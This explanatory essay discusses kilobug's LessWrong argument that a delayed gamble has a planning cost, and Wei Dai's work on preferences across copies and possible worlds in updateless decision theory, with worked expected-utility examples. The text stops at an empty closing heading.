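# "Is Risk Aversion Really Irrational?" and Wei Dai's Work on Preferences Across Copies and Possible Worlds

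## The post, its author and what risk aversion means

Risk aversion is a preference for a safe option over a gamble that pays as much or more on average. It leads people to insure their houses, and economists regard it as normal. But under the standard theory of rational choice, an agent maximises an average, so giving up some of that average for safety can seem like a mistake. *Is risk aversion really irrational ?* was published on 31 January 2012 by kilobug, a pseudonymous member of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and decision-making. It replies to "Risk aversion vs. concave utility function", a post in which another member, dvasya, concluded that a risk-averse agent cannot be rational. The reply started as a comment but outgrew the format. kilobug argues that dvasya overlooked a drawback of gambling, which is that between placing a bet and learning the result, the gambler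 knows less about the world and so plans worse.

"Is Risk Aversion Really Irrational?" was not written by Wei Dai, the cryptographer who proposed the digital currency b-money. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* has no entry between 18 November 2011 and 21 March 2012, and his argument about copies and possible worlds is in LessWrong posts from 2009. Both arguments still concern the same part of the theory, the rule of valuing each possible result separately and then adding up the values.

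### Expected utility

An outcome, in this theory, is a full description of what happens, including everything the agent cares about. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so taking a job or crossing a road is as much a lottery as a raffle ticket. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the agent, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, each weighted by its probability. In the notation of Princeton University's *Risk Aversion* (2009), a set of lecture notes on the economics of uncertainty, a lottery L with outcomes C₁ to Cₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ has the value

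EU(L) = p₁u(C₁) + p₂u(C₂) + … + pₙu(Cₙ)

and the agent picks the lottery for which this sum is largest.

Utilities come from choices among gambles. Take the best and worst things that could happen to somebody, and something in between, such as a week at the seaside. At some probability p, that person will be indifferent between the seaside for certain and a gamble with a chance p of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. That p is the utility of the seaside. Using 0 and 1 as the end points is only a convention, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no decision. Squaring them would change some choices among gambles, even though it would keep the outcomes in the same order. Economists also use the word "utility" for a bare ranking of goods, as *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on LessWrong, points out, and squaring would leave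 that ranking unchanged.

### dvasya's paperclips

dvasya's example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and has the utility function u = √p, where p is the number of clips. The curve flattens as the clips pile up. The first 15 add 3.87 to the agent's utility and the next 15 add only 1.60. An even chance of 0 or 30 clips therefore has an expected utility of 2.74, well below the 4 of a sure 16 clips. That comparison alone proves little, since the gamble averages 15 clips and a collector with no fear of risk would refuse it too. But the agent would also turn it down for a sure 8 clips (u = 2.83), giving up seven clips on average for the sake of safety, and it would be maximising expected utility when it did so. dvasya's own figures show the same thing on a smaller scale: the agent prefers a sure 16.5 clips (u = 4.06) to an even chance of 9 or 25, which averages 17 clips and has an expected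 utility of exactly 4.

Economists call this risk aversion and trace it to the concave, or flattening, shape of the utility function. dvasya wanted to keep the name for something else. Imagine a second agent with the same function that strictly prefers a sure 16 clips to the even chance of 9 or 25, although each is worth 4. A strict preference ought to survive a very slight improvement in the gamble. So move a small probability δ from the 9 clips to the 25, which raises the gamble's expected utility to

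3(½ − δ) + 5(½ + δ) = 4 + 2δ.

The agent still takes the sure 16 and gives up 2δ of utility, the only thing it wants. dvasya considers this the real bias, and one that reshaping the utility function can't remove, because the same preference would reappear on the new scale. kilobug makes the same point with rounder numbers. Given a choice between 10 units of utility for certain and a one-in-ten chance of 101, a perfect maximiser takes the gamble, because it averages 10.1.

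Vaniver, a commenter on kilobug's essay, doubted that anyone could make this error. Utility is by definition the quantity towards which an agent is neutral about risk, so a person who prefers the sure 10 has measured the utilities wrongly. Vaniver is right given how the theory constructs its numbers, because the figure for the seaside already includes any caution the person feels about gambles. dvasya's charge is meaningful only if there is another measure of how good an outcome is, defined without reference to gambles, and the agent does not value gambles by averaging it. *On The Independence Axiom* takes the two measures to be different in general, and rejects the idea that a rational agent must value a gamble at the average of how much it values the results. The dispute about paperclips is then partly about which measure should be called utility.

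### Three meanings of risk aversion

In a comment on kilobug's follow-up post, *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, benelliott distinguished three things that people mean by "risk aversion."

The most common kind of risk aversion comes from diminishing returns in some resource, such as dvasya's paperclips or food, which matters far more to a starving person than to someone with plenty to eat. An agent of this kind is averse to risk in paperclips or food but neutral about risk in utility.

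People also use "risk aversion" for a dislike of taking risks, where the risk itself affects what happens. In *Behaviors that look like risk aversion*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) gives the example of brain-eating amoebae, which kill about one person every 1.2 years in Texas. A swim in a Texas lake is therefore very unlikely to end badly, but Pruss knows that if he put his head under water there, he would worry for the next week and a half. He can reasonably decide that the swim isn't worth the worry. His choice is consistent with expected utility theory, because the worry is part of the outcome and lowers its utility.

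The last meaning is aversion to spread in utility itself. The agent has already counted everything it cares about, including worry, and still values a gamble less because its possible outcomes are far apart. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference article *Risk aversion* calls an agent risk-averse in a pure sense when it prefers a safe option to a gamble that would give it more of what it values in expectation. Only this meaning conflicts with expected utility, and benelliott called it irrational.

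The dislike of risk-taking was the hardest to classify. benelliott thought it odd but not irrational, and suspected that people who claim to have it usually have one of the others. Someone replied that many people play games of chance because they like the risk, so disliking it should be no stranger. A more technical objection was that the theorem behind expected utility leaves the agent's own state of knowledge out of the outcomes. Whether a choice is risky depends on what the agent knows, so getting money safely could not be part of an outcome in the way that getting it honestly could. That seems too strict, and another commenter asked why the peace of mind of one's family should count when one's own does not. benelliott's answer is more workable. Worry happens in a brain, so it can be included in the description of the outcome, but a penalty on the lottery itself, beyond anything that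 happens to anyone, cannot. By this test, Pruss's worry can be included, but a wish never to have run the risk cannot if the person would immediately forget the whole affair.

### The independence axiom

The independence axiom rules out aversion to spread in utility. Scott Garrabrant states the axiom, and rejects it, in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*. It concerns two gambles that both give C with probability p, where the first otherwise gives A and the second otherwise gives B. The axiom requires an agent to like the second gamble at least as much as the first if and only if it likes B at least as much as A. For example, suppose you prefer tea to coffee and a friend is going to the café. The café may have run out of hot drinks, in which case your friend will bring you water whatever you ordered. You should still order tea, because your order matters only if there are hot drinks.

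Independence is the main axiom behind the expected utility formula. As above, each outcome C is as good to the agent as a gamble with a chance u(C) of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. By independence, replacing every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble makes the lottery no better or worse. Only the best and worst outcomes then remain, and the total chance of the best is p₁u(C₁) + … + pₙu(Cₙ), which is the formula for expected utility. Value is linear in probability because each probability in this sum is multiplied by a fixed number. An extra percentage point of chance of winning a prize is therefore worth the same whether it raises the chance from 0 to 1 per cent or from 99 to 100.

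Many people do not choose that way, as a famous pair of choices named after the economist Maurice Allais brings out. *On The Independence Axiom* gives it in euros. Most people prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. Write the first preference as a comparison of expected utilities, cancel the 89 per cent chance of a million that both sides share, and what remains is

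0.11 u(1 million) > 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(0).

The second preference gives the same inequality, reversed. No utility function for money can satisfy both, however sharply it flattens, so diminishing returns cannot explain these preferences.

A dislike of risk might account for this pattern. Ending with nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million than when nothing was the likely result all along, and if these count as different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. But an agent that may treat any two outcomes as different whenever its choices require it can never break the axiom, so the axiom no longer constrains its choices. *On The Independence Axiom* instead defends the pattern as it stands, arguing that an agent faces the whole spread of possible results at once and may judge it as a whole. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of this kind, risk-weighted expected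 utility, which lets an agent give extra weight to the worse results.

According to the same essay, the best argument for independence is a result Peter Hammond published in 1988. He showed that independence follows if an agent carries out its plans and, at each step, considers only what can still happen. An agent that considers only what can still happen but violates independence will sometimes make a plan before a coin toss and want to abandon it afterwards. A trader who knows this can charge the agent once for adopting the plan and again for dropping it. One way to avoid this is to keep the plan and stop considering only what can still happen.

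### Copies, worlds and updateless choice

In his 2009 posts, Wei Dai reaches the axiom through indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where, when or which copy one is, rather than about what the world is like. If a machine duplicates a sleeping person overnight, each of the two people who wake up may know every fact about the world, including that there are now two of them, and still not know which one he is.

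Measure is the weight an agent gives to a world, or a branch of one, when many of them exist or matter. The agent weights outcomes by measure as it would by probability, but measure need not express ignorance. An agent who is certain that both results of a coin toss occur, each in its own branch, can still give each branch a measure of one half.

An updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do on each possible observation, and picks the one that looks best by the beliefs it held before observing anything. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging to show how this differs from ordinary choice. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people reliably, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for a sum c. On heads, it pays the agent a larger sum G, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. If money stands in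 for utility, the policy of paying is worth ½G − ½c before the toss, which is positive. Once the coin has landed tails, the updateless agent still pays, while an agent that looks only ahead keeps its money because paying would lose c and gain nothing.

The two best-known decision theories are causal decision theory, which values an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good the news of doing it would be. An agent following either will refuse to pay when Omega asks, although it would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. The exception is an agent with indexical uncertainty, who thinks it might be a simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction. That agent has a reason to pay under either theory, because its answer may decide whether the real agent gets G.

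## Why an unresolved gamble has a cost

Most gambles take time to settle. Someone who buys a lottery ticket has to make decisions before the draw that depend on its result, such as whether to repair the front door of a house they would leave if they won. Thinking through both cases takes effort. An agent with unlimited computing power could do it easily, but it would still have to act before it knew the result. kilobug built an example to show how this can leave the agent worse off.

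### The double bet

Clippy is a paperclip lover with dvasya's utility function, u = √p, and as much computing power as he needs. He owns 9 clips and can choose either 7 more for certain or a coin flip that gives him 18 more on heads and nothing on tails. On its own, the coin flip is the better choice, because ending up with 9 or 27 clips has an expected utility of 4.10, while having 16 for certain has a utility of 4.

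Clippy can also roll a ten-sided die for 9 clips. He gets 100 clips if it lands on 1 or 2, and nothing otherwise. Whether he should roll depends on how many clips he has.

| Clips held | Utility if he keeps them | Expected utility if he rolls |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 4.19 |
| 27 | 5.20 | 5.57 |

Suppose the coin lands before Clippy has to decide about the die. After tails he keeps his 9 clips, worth 3, and after heads he rolls the die, which is worth 5.57. Choosing the coin is therefore worth the average, 4.28 (calculated from the post's figures, not stated there). The sure clips are worth 4.19, so he should choose the coin.

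Now suppose that the coin flip and the sure clips both come a day later, and that Clippy has to decide today whether to roll the die. If he has chosen the coin and rolls, he has a 40 per cent chance of ending up with no clips, and his expected utility is 3.78, compared with 4.10 if he doesn't roll. The coin is now worth at most 4.10 and the sure clips are worth 4.19, so he should take the sure clips.

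The delay causes the entire change. The coin beats the sure clips by about 0.10 when no die is offered, and by almost exactly the same margin when the die comes after the coin has landed. The coin falls behind only when Clippy has to decide about the die first, because he can no longer roll after heads and abstain after tails. Rolling after heads would have gained him 0.37, and heads comes up half the time, so deciding without knowing the coin's result loses him about 0.185 on average.

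The example shows that this cost can be decisive, but not that it often is. kilobug used a short computer program to find numbers that would produce the reversal, and a small change undoes it: if heads yielded 20 clips instead of 18, Clippy should choose the coin despite the delay. The reversal also depends on Clippy knowing in advance that the die will be offered. If he doesn't know, the coin is still the sensible choice, and he will have to turn the die down when it is offered. kilobug's other example is a young hunter-gatherer who tries an unfamiliar fruit and then hesitates to fight a rival that day, in case the fruit makes him ill.

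### The general rule

Let a be an action that the agent must choose before learning the outcome x, and let u(a, x) be the utility of doing a and then getting x. The value of a lottery L, which gives each outcome the probability L(x), is

V(L) = maxₐ Σₓ L(x) u(a, x)

In words, the agent works out the expected utility of each action and picks the action for which it is highest.

Now suppose a coin decides which of two lotteries, L₁ or L₂, the agent will face. If the agent sees the coin before acting, it can choose the best action for whichever lottery has come up. If it has to act first, one action must serve for both. That action can't do better in L₁ than the best action for L₁, or better in L₂ than the best action for L₂. So

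V(½L₁ + ½L₂) ≤ ½V(L₁) + ½V(L₂)

and the same holds for any other probabilities. Mathematicians call a function with this property convex. An unresolved mixture is never worth more than the average of its parts, and it is worth less unless some single action is best for both. The difference is the most utility that the agent should give up to see the coin before acting.

In a comment on kilobug's post, steven0461 gave a simpler example. Someone who likes soup and steak equally will still prefer either one to a random choice between them, because with a random choice they don't know whether to get a spoon or a knife. If a meal is worth 1 with the right cutlery and 0 with the wrong cutlery, then soup or steak for certain is worth 1, but an even chance of each is worth ½.

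This example shows that the argument is more general than kilobug's version. The post attributes the loss from delay to a concave utility function, but the choice between soup and steak involves no such function. Concavity matters in Clippy's case only because it makes the value of a roll depend on how many clips he has. If every clip were worth the same to him, a roll would gain him 11 clips on average however many he had, so he would always roll and would lose nothing from the delay.

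Another commenter objected that kilobug had explained an aversion to uncertainty, not to risk. Someone who buys a very expensive lottery ticket a few seconds before the draw takes a great risk, but has no time to make any decision that depends on the result, so not knowing it does practically no harm. The objection is correct. The soup and steak example is the reverse case, since the two meals are equally good but not knowing which it will be is still a disadvantage. The argument therefore supports a preference for early answers, but not an aversion to spread in utility, which is what the independence axiom forbids.

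### Allowing for the cost

Vaniver advised putting the cost into the utility function. If a gamble yields 0 or 100 calories and redoing your plans takes 50, it is really a gamble between losing 50 and gaining 50. kilobug objected that a utility function should cover only what an agent wants for its own sake, and being well placed to plan is useful only as a means. kilobug also argued that Vaniver's approach would start a regress. To know how a gamble will affect later choices, the agent must evaluate the later gambles, which requires evaluating the ones after those, and kilobug saw no reason to think the calculation would end.

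Vaniver is right about effort, since calories burned in planning are part of the outcome. The cost of not knowing is different, and doesn't need its own term in the utility function. Clippy's function was √p throughout, and the cost was the difference between the best he could do with the information and without it. The regress doesn't have to be infinite either. If the agent can list its future decisions, it can solve the last one first and work backwards, which is how the 4.28 was calculated. But people can't list all their future decisions, so kilobug's worry is a practical one for them.

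The post therefore ends by suggesting that, instead of doing the whole calculation, an agent could mark down every risky option by some average amount, and by more if the wait is longer. Convexity supports the direction of this correction, because learning a result later never makes planning easier, but the right amount is harder to find. One commenter pointed out that it should also depend on how likely a relevant decision is to arise during the wait. An hour's wait for a test result matters a great deal if a surgeon needs the answer now, while a bet on an election ten years away can leave everyone's plans unaffected.

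The harm from an unresolved gamble can also grow faster than the stakes. Suppose you have to fix your spending before you know your income, and the harm is the square of your error. If your income will be either 1 unit above or 1 unit below the plan, the expected harm is 1, but if it will be 2 units above or below, the expected harm is 4. A penalty proportional to the stakes would here be too large for small bets or too small for large ones.

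Penalizing risk can sometimes lead to the worse choice. Dmytry, another commenter on kilobug's post, imagined someone with $100 who expects to be offered a 10 per cent chance of $1 million tomorrow, for a stake of $110. An even chance of winning $10 or losing $100 loses $45 on average, but it is well worth taking today if this person has no other way to get the missing $10. A commenter called mfb expected a little risk aversion to do well against a wide range of possible future bets, but admitted that this was only intuition.

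As a rule of thumb, the penalty makes sense for large gambles that take a long time to resolve and have other plans depending on the outcome, such as applying for a job in another city when your lease is up for renewal. Applying it to every gamble would also penalize those that resolve immediately, which don't have the drawback it is meant to account for.

### Ecuador, Iceland and a laptop

In the follow-up post, *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, kilobug went further and argued that a rational agent need not accept the independence axiom. The axiom is an assumption of the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM) proved about expected utility.

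kilobug would most like to win a trip to Ecuador, then a laptop, then a trip to Iceland. By independence, an even chance of Ecuador or the laptop should be better than an even chance of Ecuador or Iceland. But if both possible prizes are trips, the winner can ask for time off, buy a backpack and apply for a passport before learning the destination. If one of them is a laptop, these preparations may be wasted, and it is also hard to know whether to buy a laptop in the meantime. So the two trips might reasonably be the better gamble.

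The comments on the follow-up include a numerical example of the effect. A trip around the world is worth $2,000 to you but requires $100 of paperwork in advance, and a driving licence is worth $1,850. If you are certain to get whichever you choose, the trip is better by $50. If you have only an even chance of getting your choice, you still have to spend the full $100, so the trip is worth $900 on average and the licence $925. You prefer the licence whenever the chance of winning is below two-thirds.

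benelliott and another commenter, Nisan, replied that the axiom was fine and the options were badly described, because "a trip to Ecuador" is too vague to count as an outcome. benelliott split each prize into two outcomes, one with preparation and one without, so that a laptop is not the same outcome as a laptop plus a wasted backpack. Nisan used whole histories, including the weeks of not knowing.

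Independence applies only when the losers in both gambles end up with the same outcome. Here, an unlucky traveller is out $100 and an unlucky learner driver isn't, so the axiom doesn't apply. If the passport office refunded the losers, the gamble on the trip would be worth $950, more than the gamble on the licence, as independence requires.

kilobug thought that this defence left the axiom with nothing to say. If an outcome includes everything, it includes the memory of what else might have happened. An apple from a lottery that might have given you cholera comes with the knowledge of a narrow escape, and you may enjoy it less if you had an apple-loving friend who died of cholera. On this view, no outcome ever turns up in two different lotteries, and an axiom about changing one outcome while keeping the rest the same can never be used.

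benelliott agreed that no two real outcomes are exactly alike. But there are no perfectly straight lines either, and geometry still works for the edge of a desk. The memory of a missed alternative usually matters little compared with the prize, so people can safely ignore it. Decisions made during a long wait may matter a lot, and then they belong in the description. kilobug came close to accepting this, but wanted to know how anyone could recognise the cases in which the approximation fails. benelliott's rule about long waits was the only answer on offer.

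Nisan and benelliott are right that the example does not violate independence, but their defence also means that the axiom rules out more than kilobug allowed. benelliott distinguished outcomes by what the agent does, not by what else it might have won, so "Ecuador after preparing" can appear in any number of lotteries. For any one action, the sum inside V(L) is an ordinary average, and independence holds. The difficulty of planning therefore can't justify violating independence when the action is fixed or the result comes immediately. This applies to the Allais choices, where kilobug thought the value of certainty might justify taking the sure prize. As benelliott pointed out, a few seconds of uncertainty leave no time for decisions that depend on the result.

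But kilobug did establish that independence can fail when prizes are described the way people nearly always describe them, such as "a trip" or "a laptop". Before people can use the theory, they have to decide which intermediate choices to include in the outcomes, and the axioms don't specify which. The number of combinations also grows very quickly. Another commenter, gwern, replied that this makes the theory hard to compute, not false, and that approximations are unavoidable.

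The title of the follow-up is close to the reverse of an older result. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed that an agent who violates independence will sometimes turn down free information. Suppose someone has the Allais preference for a 10 per cent chance of five million over an 11 per cent chance of one million, but would choose a sure million over a 10 in 11 chance of five million. Imagine the first choice as a draw with 100 tickets, of which 89 lose whatever the person chooses. Before the person chooses, a friend offers to reveal whether their ticket is among the other 11. If it is, the person will take the sure million, so accepting the offer amounts to choosing the 11 per cent chance of one million. The person prefers the 10 per cent chance of five million, and so would rather not be told. An agent that satisfies independence never has this reason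 to avoid free information.

Wakker knew that people also avoid information for other reasons, such as fear of bad news or the effort of absorbing information. He thought that a fuller model of the decision should include these reasons, and that they didn't justify abandoning the axiom. He admitted that this defence may look circular, since its supporters can answer any violation by saying that the model left something out. kilobug makes much the same complaint about complete outcomes.

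### The economics of delayed lotteries

Forty years before kilobug's first post, economists had already studied the disadvantage of waiting for a gamble's result. In *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, Spence and Zeckhauser (1972) studied people who must decide how much to spend before they learn the result of a lottery over their income. These people ultimately care about how much they consume and when. Even if those preferences follow expected utility theory exactly, their ranking of income lotteries can seem to violate it.

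*Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty* (Ergin and Sarver, 2015) gives the example of a worker who may get a promotion several years from now. If she finds out today that she will get it, she can save less or borrow, and start living better now. If she has to wait for the news, spending more now could leave her in debt if she isn't promoted. Finding out early is worth something to her even though it doesn't change her chance of promotion or the date of the pay rise.

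Economists call these preferences induced, because they result from the choices people make while they wait. *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and Induced Preferences* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) and *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (Machina, 1984) developed the general theory, and V(L) above is a simple example of the preferences they studied. In this theory, independence holds for complete descriptions of what the agent does and gets, as Nisan said in the argument about Ecuador, but it can fail for the prizes alone, as kilobug said.

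Bordley (1988), in *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution*, derived a formula for the utility of a fairly small gamble with a delayed result. The formula agreed with many observations by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people choose between gambles. Delay may therefore cause some apparently irrational choices, though other theories can account for the same observations.

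Ergin and Sarver proved a kind of converse to the convexity result. If someone prefers early answers and satisfies certain other axioms, an economist can always describe them as taking some hidden action before the answer arrives, such as buying a house, preparing mentally for disappointment, or working out what to do in each case. Their example is a procedure that assigns children to schools according to families' rankings. A family that wants to buy a house near the school will benefit if the whole procedure takes place earlier. This doesn't help a family that dislikes the work of ranking schools it could never get into, because it needs to know which schools are open to it before it draws up the list.

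## Wei Dai on choices that affect several copies or worlds

Nisan answered kilobug by treating whole histories of the world as outcomes. In June 2009, Wei Dai had raised a question on LessWrong about histories in which the same agent appears more than once. The independence axiom lets an agent value what a choice does in one possible world without considering the others. That is plausible when only one of the worlds is actual, since the events in the others never happen. But two copies of a person can live in the same world, where the actions of both actually happen. Events where one copy lives can physically affect the place where the other lives, or change how much the agent cares about what happens there.

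One commenter worked out a physical case in which you enter a room, press one of two buttons, forget all about it, and then do the same again. Each press of button X pays $100 with probability p. Button Y pays $150 with probability p, but it can pay only once. You can't tell the two visits apart, so you will press the same button both times. On average X pays 200p dollars and Y pays 150(2p − p²), so Y is better when p is below two-thirds and X is better when p is above it. Independence doesn't imply that Y is better for every p, even though $150 is always better than $100. "A chance p of $150" is the wrong description of Y, because a press on one visit can use up the prize for the other.

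### The vaccine game

In Wei Dai's own example, which concerns preferences, a machine copies you in your sleep, and the two of you wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. You think alike, so you will both press the same button, and it should be C.

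Wei Dai gives no probabilities, but suppose that exactly one vaccine works and that either is equally likely to be the one.

| Button | Chance that a given copy becomes immune | Average number of immune copies | Chance that at least one becomes immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| C | ½ | 1 | 1 |

Button C is clearly the best, but a copy that considered only its own immunity would have no reason to prefer any button over the others. If getting vaccine A is as good for that copy as getting vaccine B, independence implies that an even chance of each is just as good as either.

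Wei Dai argued that "both of us get vaccine A" has a utility but "I get vaccine A" does not, because its value depends on what the other copy gets. But once the outcomes are described for both copies together, pressing a button has the same consequences whichever copy you are, so the probability of being the original plays no part in the decision. He concluded that such probabilities would need a new, practical meaning in an extended decision theory. Until they had one, he thought, it was not completely clear what people were disagreeing about in puzzles such as Sleeping Beauty, where someone wakes once or twice, without remembering any earlier waking, and has to say how likely it is that a coin landed heads.

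Expected utility theory also recommends C if the outcomes are whole worlds, because C is certain to achieve the goal and the other buttons have only an even chance. Another commenter retold the game without any copying. Two strangers in differently numbered rooms win $100 each if they press different numbers, and their buttons are labeled "1", "2" and "my room number". The commenter asked what was so interesting about it. The game poses little challenge to expected utility over whole worlds. It shows that an agent can't always value each location separately and add up the results, but it gives no reason to dislike spread in total value. C is better because a second immune copy adds nothing to the goal. Someone who valued every immune copy equally would be indifferent between the buttons, since each produces one on average.

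### Trade between possible worlds

In the comments, Vladimir Nesov argued that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because possible worlds can trade with each other. An agent in one world can work out what an agent in another would do and respond to it, even though no signal passes between them. Counterfactual mugging is one such trade, in which Omega rewards the agent in one branch for what it would pay in the other. Nesov regarded independence as an approximation that is good enough only while minds are too limited to study other worlds.

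Counterfactual mugging doesn't violate the axiom, though it may seem to. Keeping $50 is better than paying it, but an even chance of paying $50 and otherwise receiving a million is better than an even chance of keeping the $50 and otherwise receiving nothing. The axiom doesn't apply here because the two gambles also differ in what happens otherwise, as with kilobug's unlucky travellers. Nesov's comment is more convincing as a warning about where the axiom can be used. If agents can predict one another well enough, very few choices will affect one world and leave all the others unchanged.

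Wei Dai thought the idea had fairly radical implications. Two agents who can read each other's source code might both do better by compromising on a single set of preferences. The same reasoning applies to agents in different worlds if they can trade. He asked whether all sufficiently intelligent agents everywhere should end up with the same preferences, and added that these would not necessarily take the form of expected utility.

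### Utility over several worlds at once

Two months later, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), Wei Dai set out the theory that became UDT. The agent is a program, S, which receives its memories and sensory data as an input X and returns an output Y. It treats each universe it might be in as a larger program that runs S. Choosing Y determines what S returns wherever it receives X, so one choice can affect several universes. The choice can also affect a universe that contains only an accurate prediction of S.

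Call the histories of these universes E₁, E₂ and so on. If the agent cares about what happens in each one independently of the others, its preferences are additive across worlds:

U(E₁, E₂, …) = w₁u(E₁) + w₂u(E₂) + …

The weights w form a probability distribution over the universes. In general, though, U can be any function of the whole list, not necessarily a sum.

Suppose two worlds have equal weight. A safe policy gives a utility of 4 in each, and a risky policy gives 10 in one and 0 in the other. An additive agent compares the averages, 4 and 5, and chooses the risky policy. A cautious agent that judges each policy by its lowest utility chooses the safe one.

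| Policy | Utility in the two worlds | Value to the additive agent | Value to the cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Risky | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 |

The additive agent chooses the risky policy and the cautious agent chooses the safe one. For the cautious agent, improving one world from 4 to 10 is worth 6 if the other world is at 10, and nothing if it is at 0.

If only one of the worlds is real and the agent doesn't know which, the cautious agent is averse to spread in utility and violates the independence axiom. If both are real, the risky policy is certain to produce one good world and one bad one, so it isn't a gamble. The agent avoids it because it dislikes the inequality between the two worlds.

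UDT permits either attitude. It also permits an agent that judges a list by its highest entry, which would choose the risky policy even if it gave only 5 and 0. Wei Dai offers no argument for any of these preferences, and the agent in his version of counterfactual mugging is additive. It starts with $100. In one branch Omega asks for the $100, and in the other Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid. An agent that would pay ends up with nothing in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050, while one that wouldn't has $100 in both. The cautious agent would refuse to pay, because its lowest entry would fall from $100 to nothing. So an agent can be fully updateless and still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, the example people most often use to explain UDT.

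U can't represent a copy's selfish preferences. A copy in the vaccine game may want the working vaccine for itself, but a history that describes both copies from the outside doesn't identify either as "me". Wei Dai later listed this among the unsolved problems of UDT, since people do seem to have such preferences.

### Apples, oranges and the digits of π

In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (October 2009), Wei Dai asked why human preferences seem to satisfy the independence axiom, at least approximately. He left indexical uncertainty aside because he thought the axiom definitely failed there. He doubted that the threat of exploitation by a clever trader was enough to explain why it seemed to hold elsewhere.

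Wei Dai's example in the comments has three boxes. Two are transparent and free, one holding an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque and costs a penny, and a coin toss has decided which fruit it holds. The universe ends as soon as you have eaten. Someone who maximises expected utility, and doesn't mind which fruit goes with which side of the coin, has no reason to spend the penny. But a UDT agent may want an apple in one world and an orange in the other, and the opaque box is the only way to get that. Wei Dai remarked that such an agent has no particular belief about which of the two worlds is real, because its preferences don't separate into probabilities and utilities.

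Not knowing a result can only make a mixture less attractive, as it did with soup and steak. It therefore can't explain this purchase, and the buyer must care about the combination of worlds.

A commenter suggested a more familiar violation of independence, in which a Nintendo is the better console if you have a Nintendo game and a PlayStation is better if you have a PlayStation game. Wei Dai replied that the console and the game are in the same world, where expected utility theory already assigns a utility to the two together. Independence would fail only if your choice of console in one world depended on which game you had in another. The same reply applies to his own vaccine game, where both copies are in one world.

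Even the cautious agent still averages over one kind of uncertainty. It can't always calculate what a program will do, so Wei Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition" that assigns a probability to each possible list of histories for each output. The agent then chooses the output Y with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) U(E₁, E₂, …)

where the sum runs over the possible lists. This is ordinary expected utility, with lists of histories as the outcomes. One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* therefore denied that UDT violates the axiom. When it chooses a policy it still has a numerical utility function, though not over the things to which a more conventional agent would assign utilities.

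The difference matters for risk. Suppose the cautious agent can have 4 in both worlds, or can bet on whether some remote digit of π is even, with a utility of 10 if it is and 0 otherwise. The digit is the same in every world, so the bet leads to either (10, 10) or (0, 0). If the agent considers these equally likely, the bet is worth 5 and it accepts. If the same bet were on a coin that lands heads in one world and tails in the other, it would lead to (10, 0), and the agent would refuse. These choices make sense if the agent dislikes inequality between worlds that both exist, but they would be a strange result of disliking risk.

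### A hundred identical copies

Wei Dai came closest to the subject of risk in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (November 2009). In its thought experiment, Omega tells you that you live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in lockstep in different places. The organisation that pays for the servers is nearly out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one running until the universe ends, or it can stake its remaining money on a fair bet at 99 to 1. If it wins, all 100 copies continue, and if it loses, none do. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, so the utilitarian organisation is indifferent and lets you decide.

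Wei Dai would keep the one copy, and guessed that most people would too. His intuition was that extra identical copies add little value as long as one survives. This conflicts with the utilitarian practice of valuing each individual separately and adding up the results. He explained in a comment that he had been asking whether individuals should be independent of one another the way possible worlds are in expected utility theory, and had thought of a case where it seemed they should not be.

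One commenter put the preference down to risk aversion, saying that they would usually take a certainty of some amount over a 1 per cent chance of a hundred times as much. Another replied that this explains nothing until we know what the copies are worth. Caution about money comes from diminishing returns, and whether copies have them too was exactly what Wei Dai had asked. The reply is right. Let v(n) be the value of having n copies, with v(0) = 0. Keeping one is better than betting whenever

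v(1) > 0.01 v(100)

that is, whenever a hundred copies are worth less than a hundred times as much as one. An agent with diminishing returns in copies will refuse the bet while maximising expected utility, just as dvasya's collector refuses bets in paperclips.

Identical copies may also share a single experience, which would leave no separate experiences to add up. The discussion covered a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or one. If they share one, keeping a single copy preserves everything, while the bet carries a 99 per cent risk of losing it all. Wei Dai asked whether this explained the whole preference, or whether two identical streams of experience might exist and still not be worth twice as much as one.

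The strongest challenge to his intuition came from a commenter who added another 50 copies, which are run by somebody richer and are certain to continue. Indifference between the two options then seems more reasonable. If the value of n copies is √n, for instance, the original choice is between 1 and 0.1, but with the additional copies it is between 7.14 and 7.12. The commenter still thought that switching off all 100 copies and spending the money on a good time was worse than either option. Anyone who cares only that at least one copy survives can't agree, because the other 50 already guarantee that.

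Wei Dai admitted that he had no good solution and that some of his own ideas conflicted with the intuition. Copies of us may also exist in other quantum branches and possible worlds, and if one surviving copy were enough, we should hardly mind dying here. But most people do mind, and he knew of no theory that explained why copies on another server should count as a replacement when copies in another branch don't.

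### Caring about worlds that did not happen

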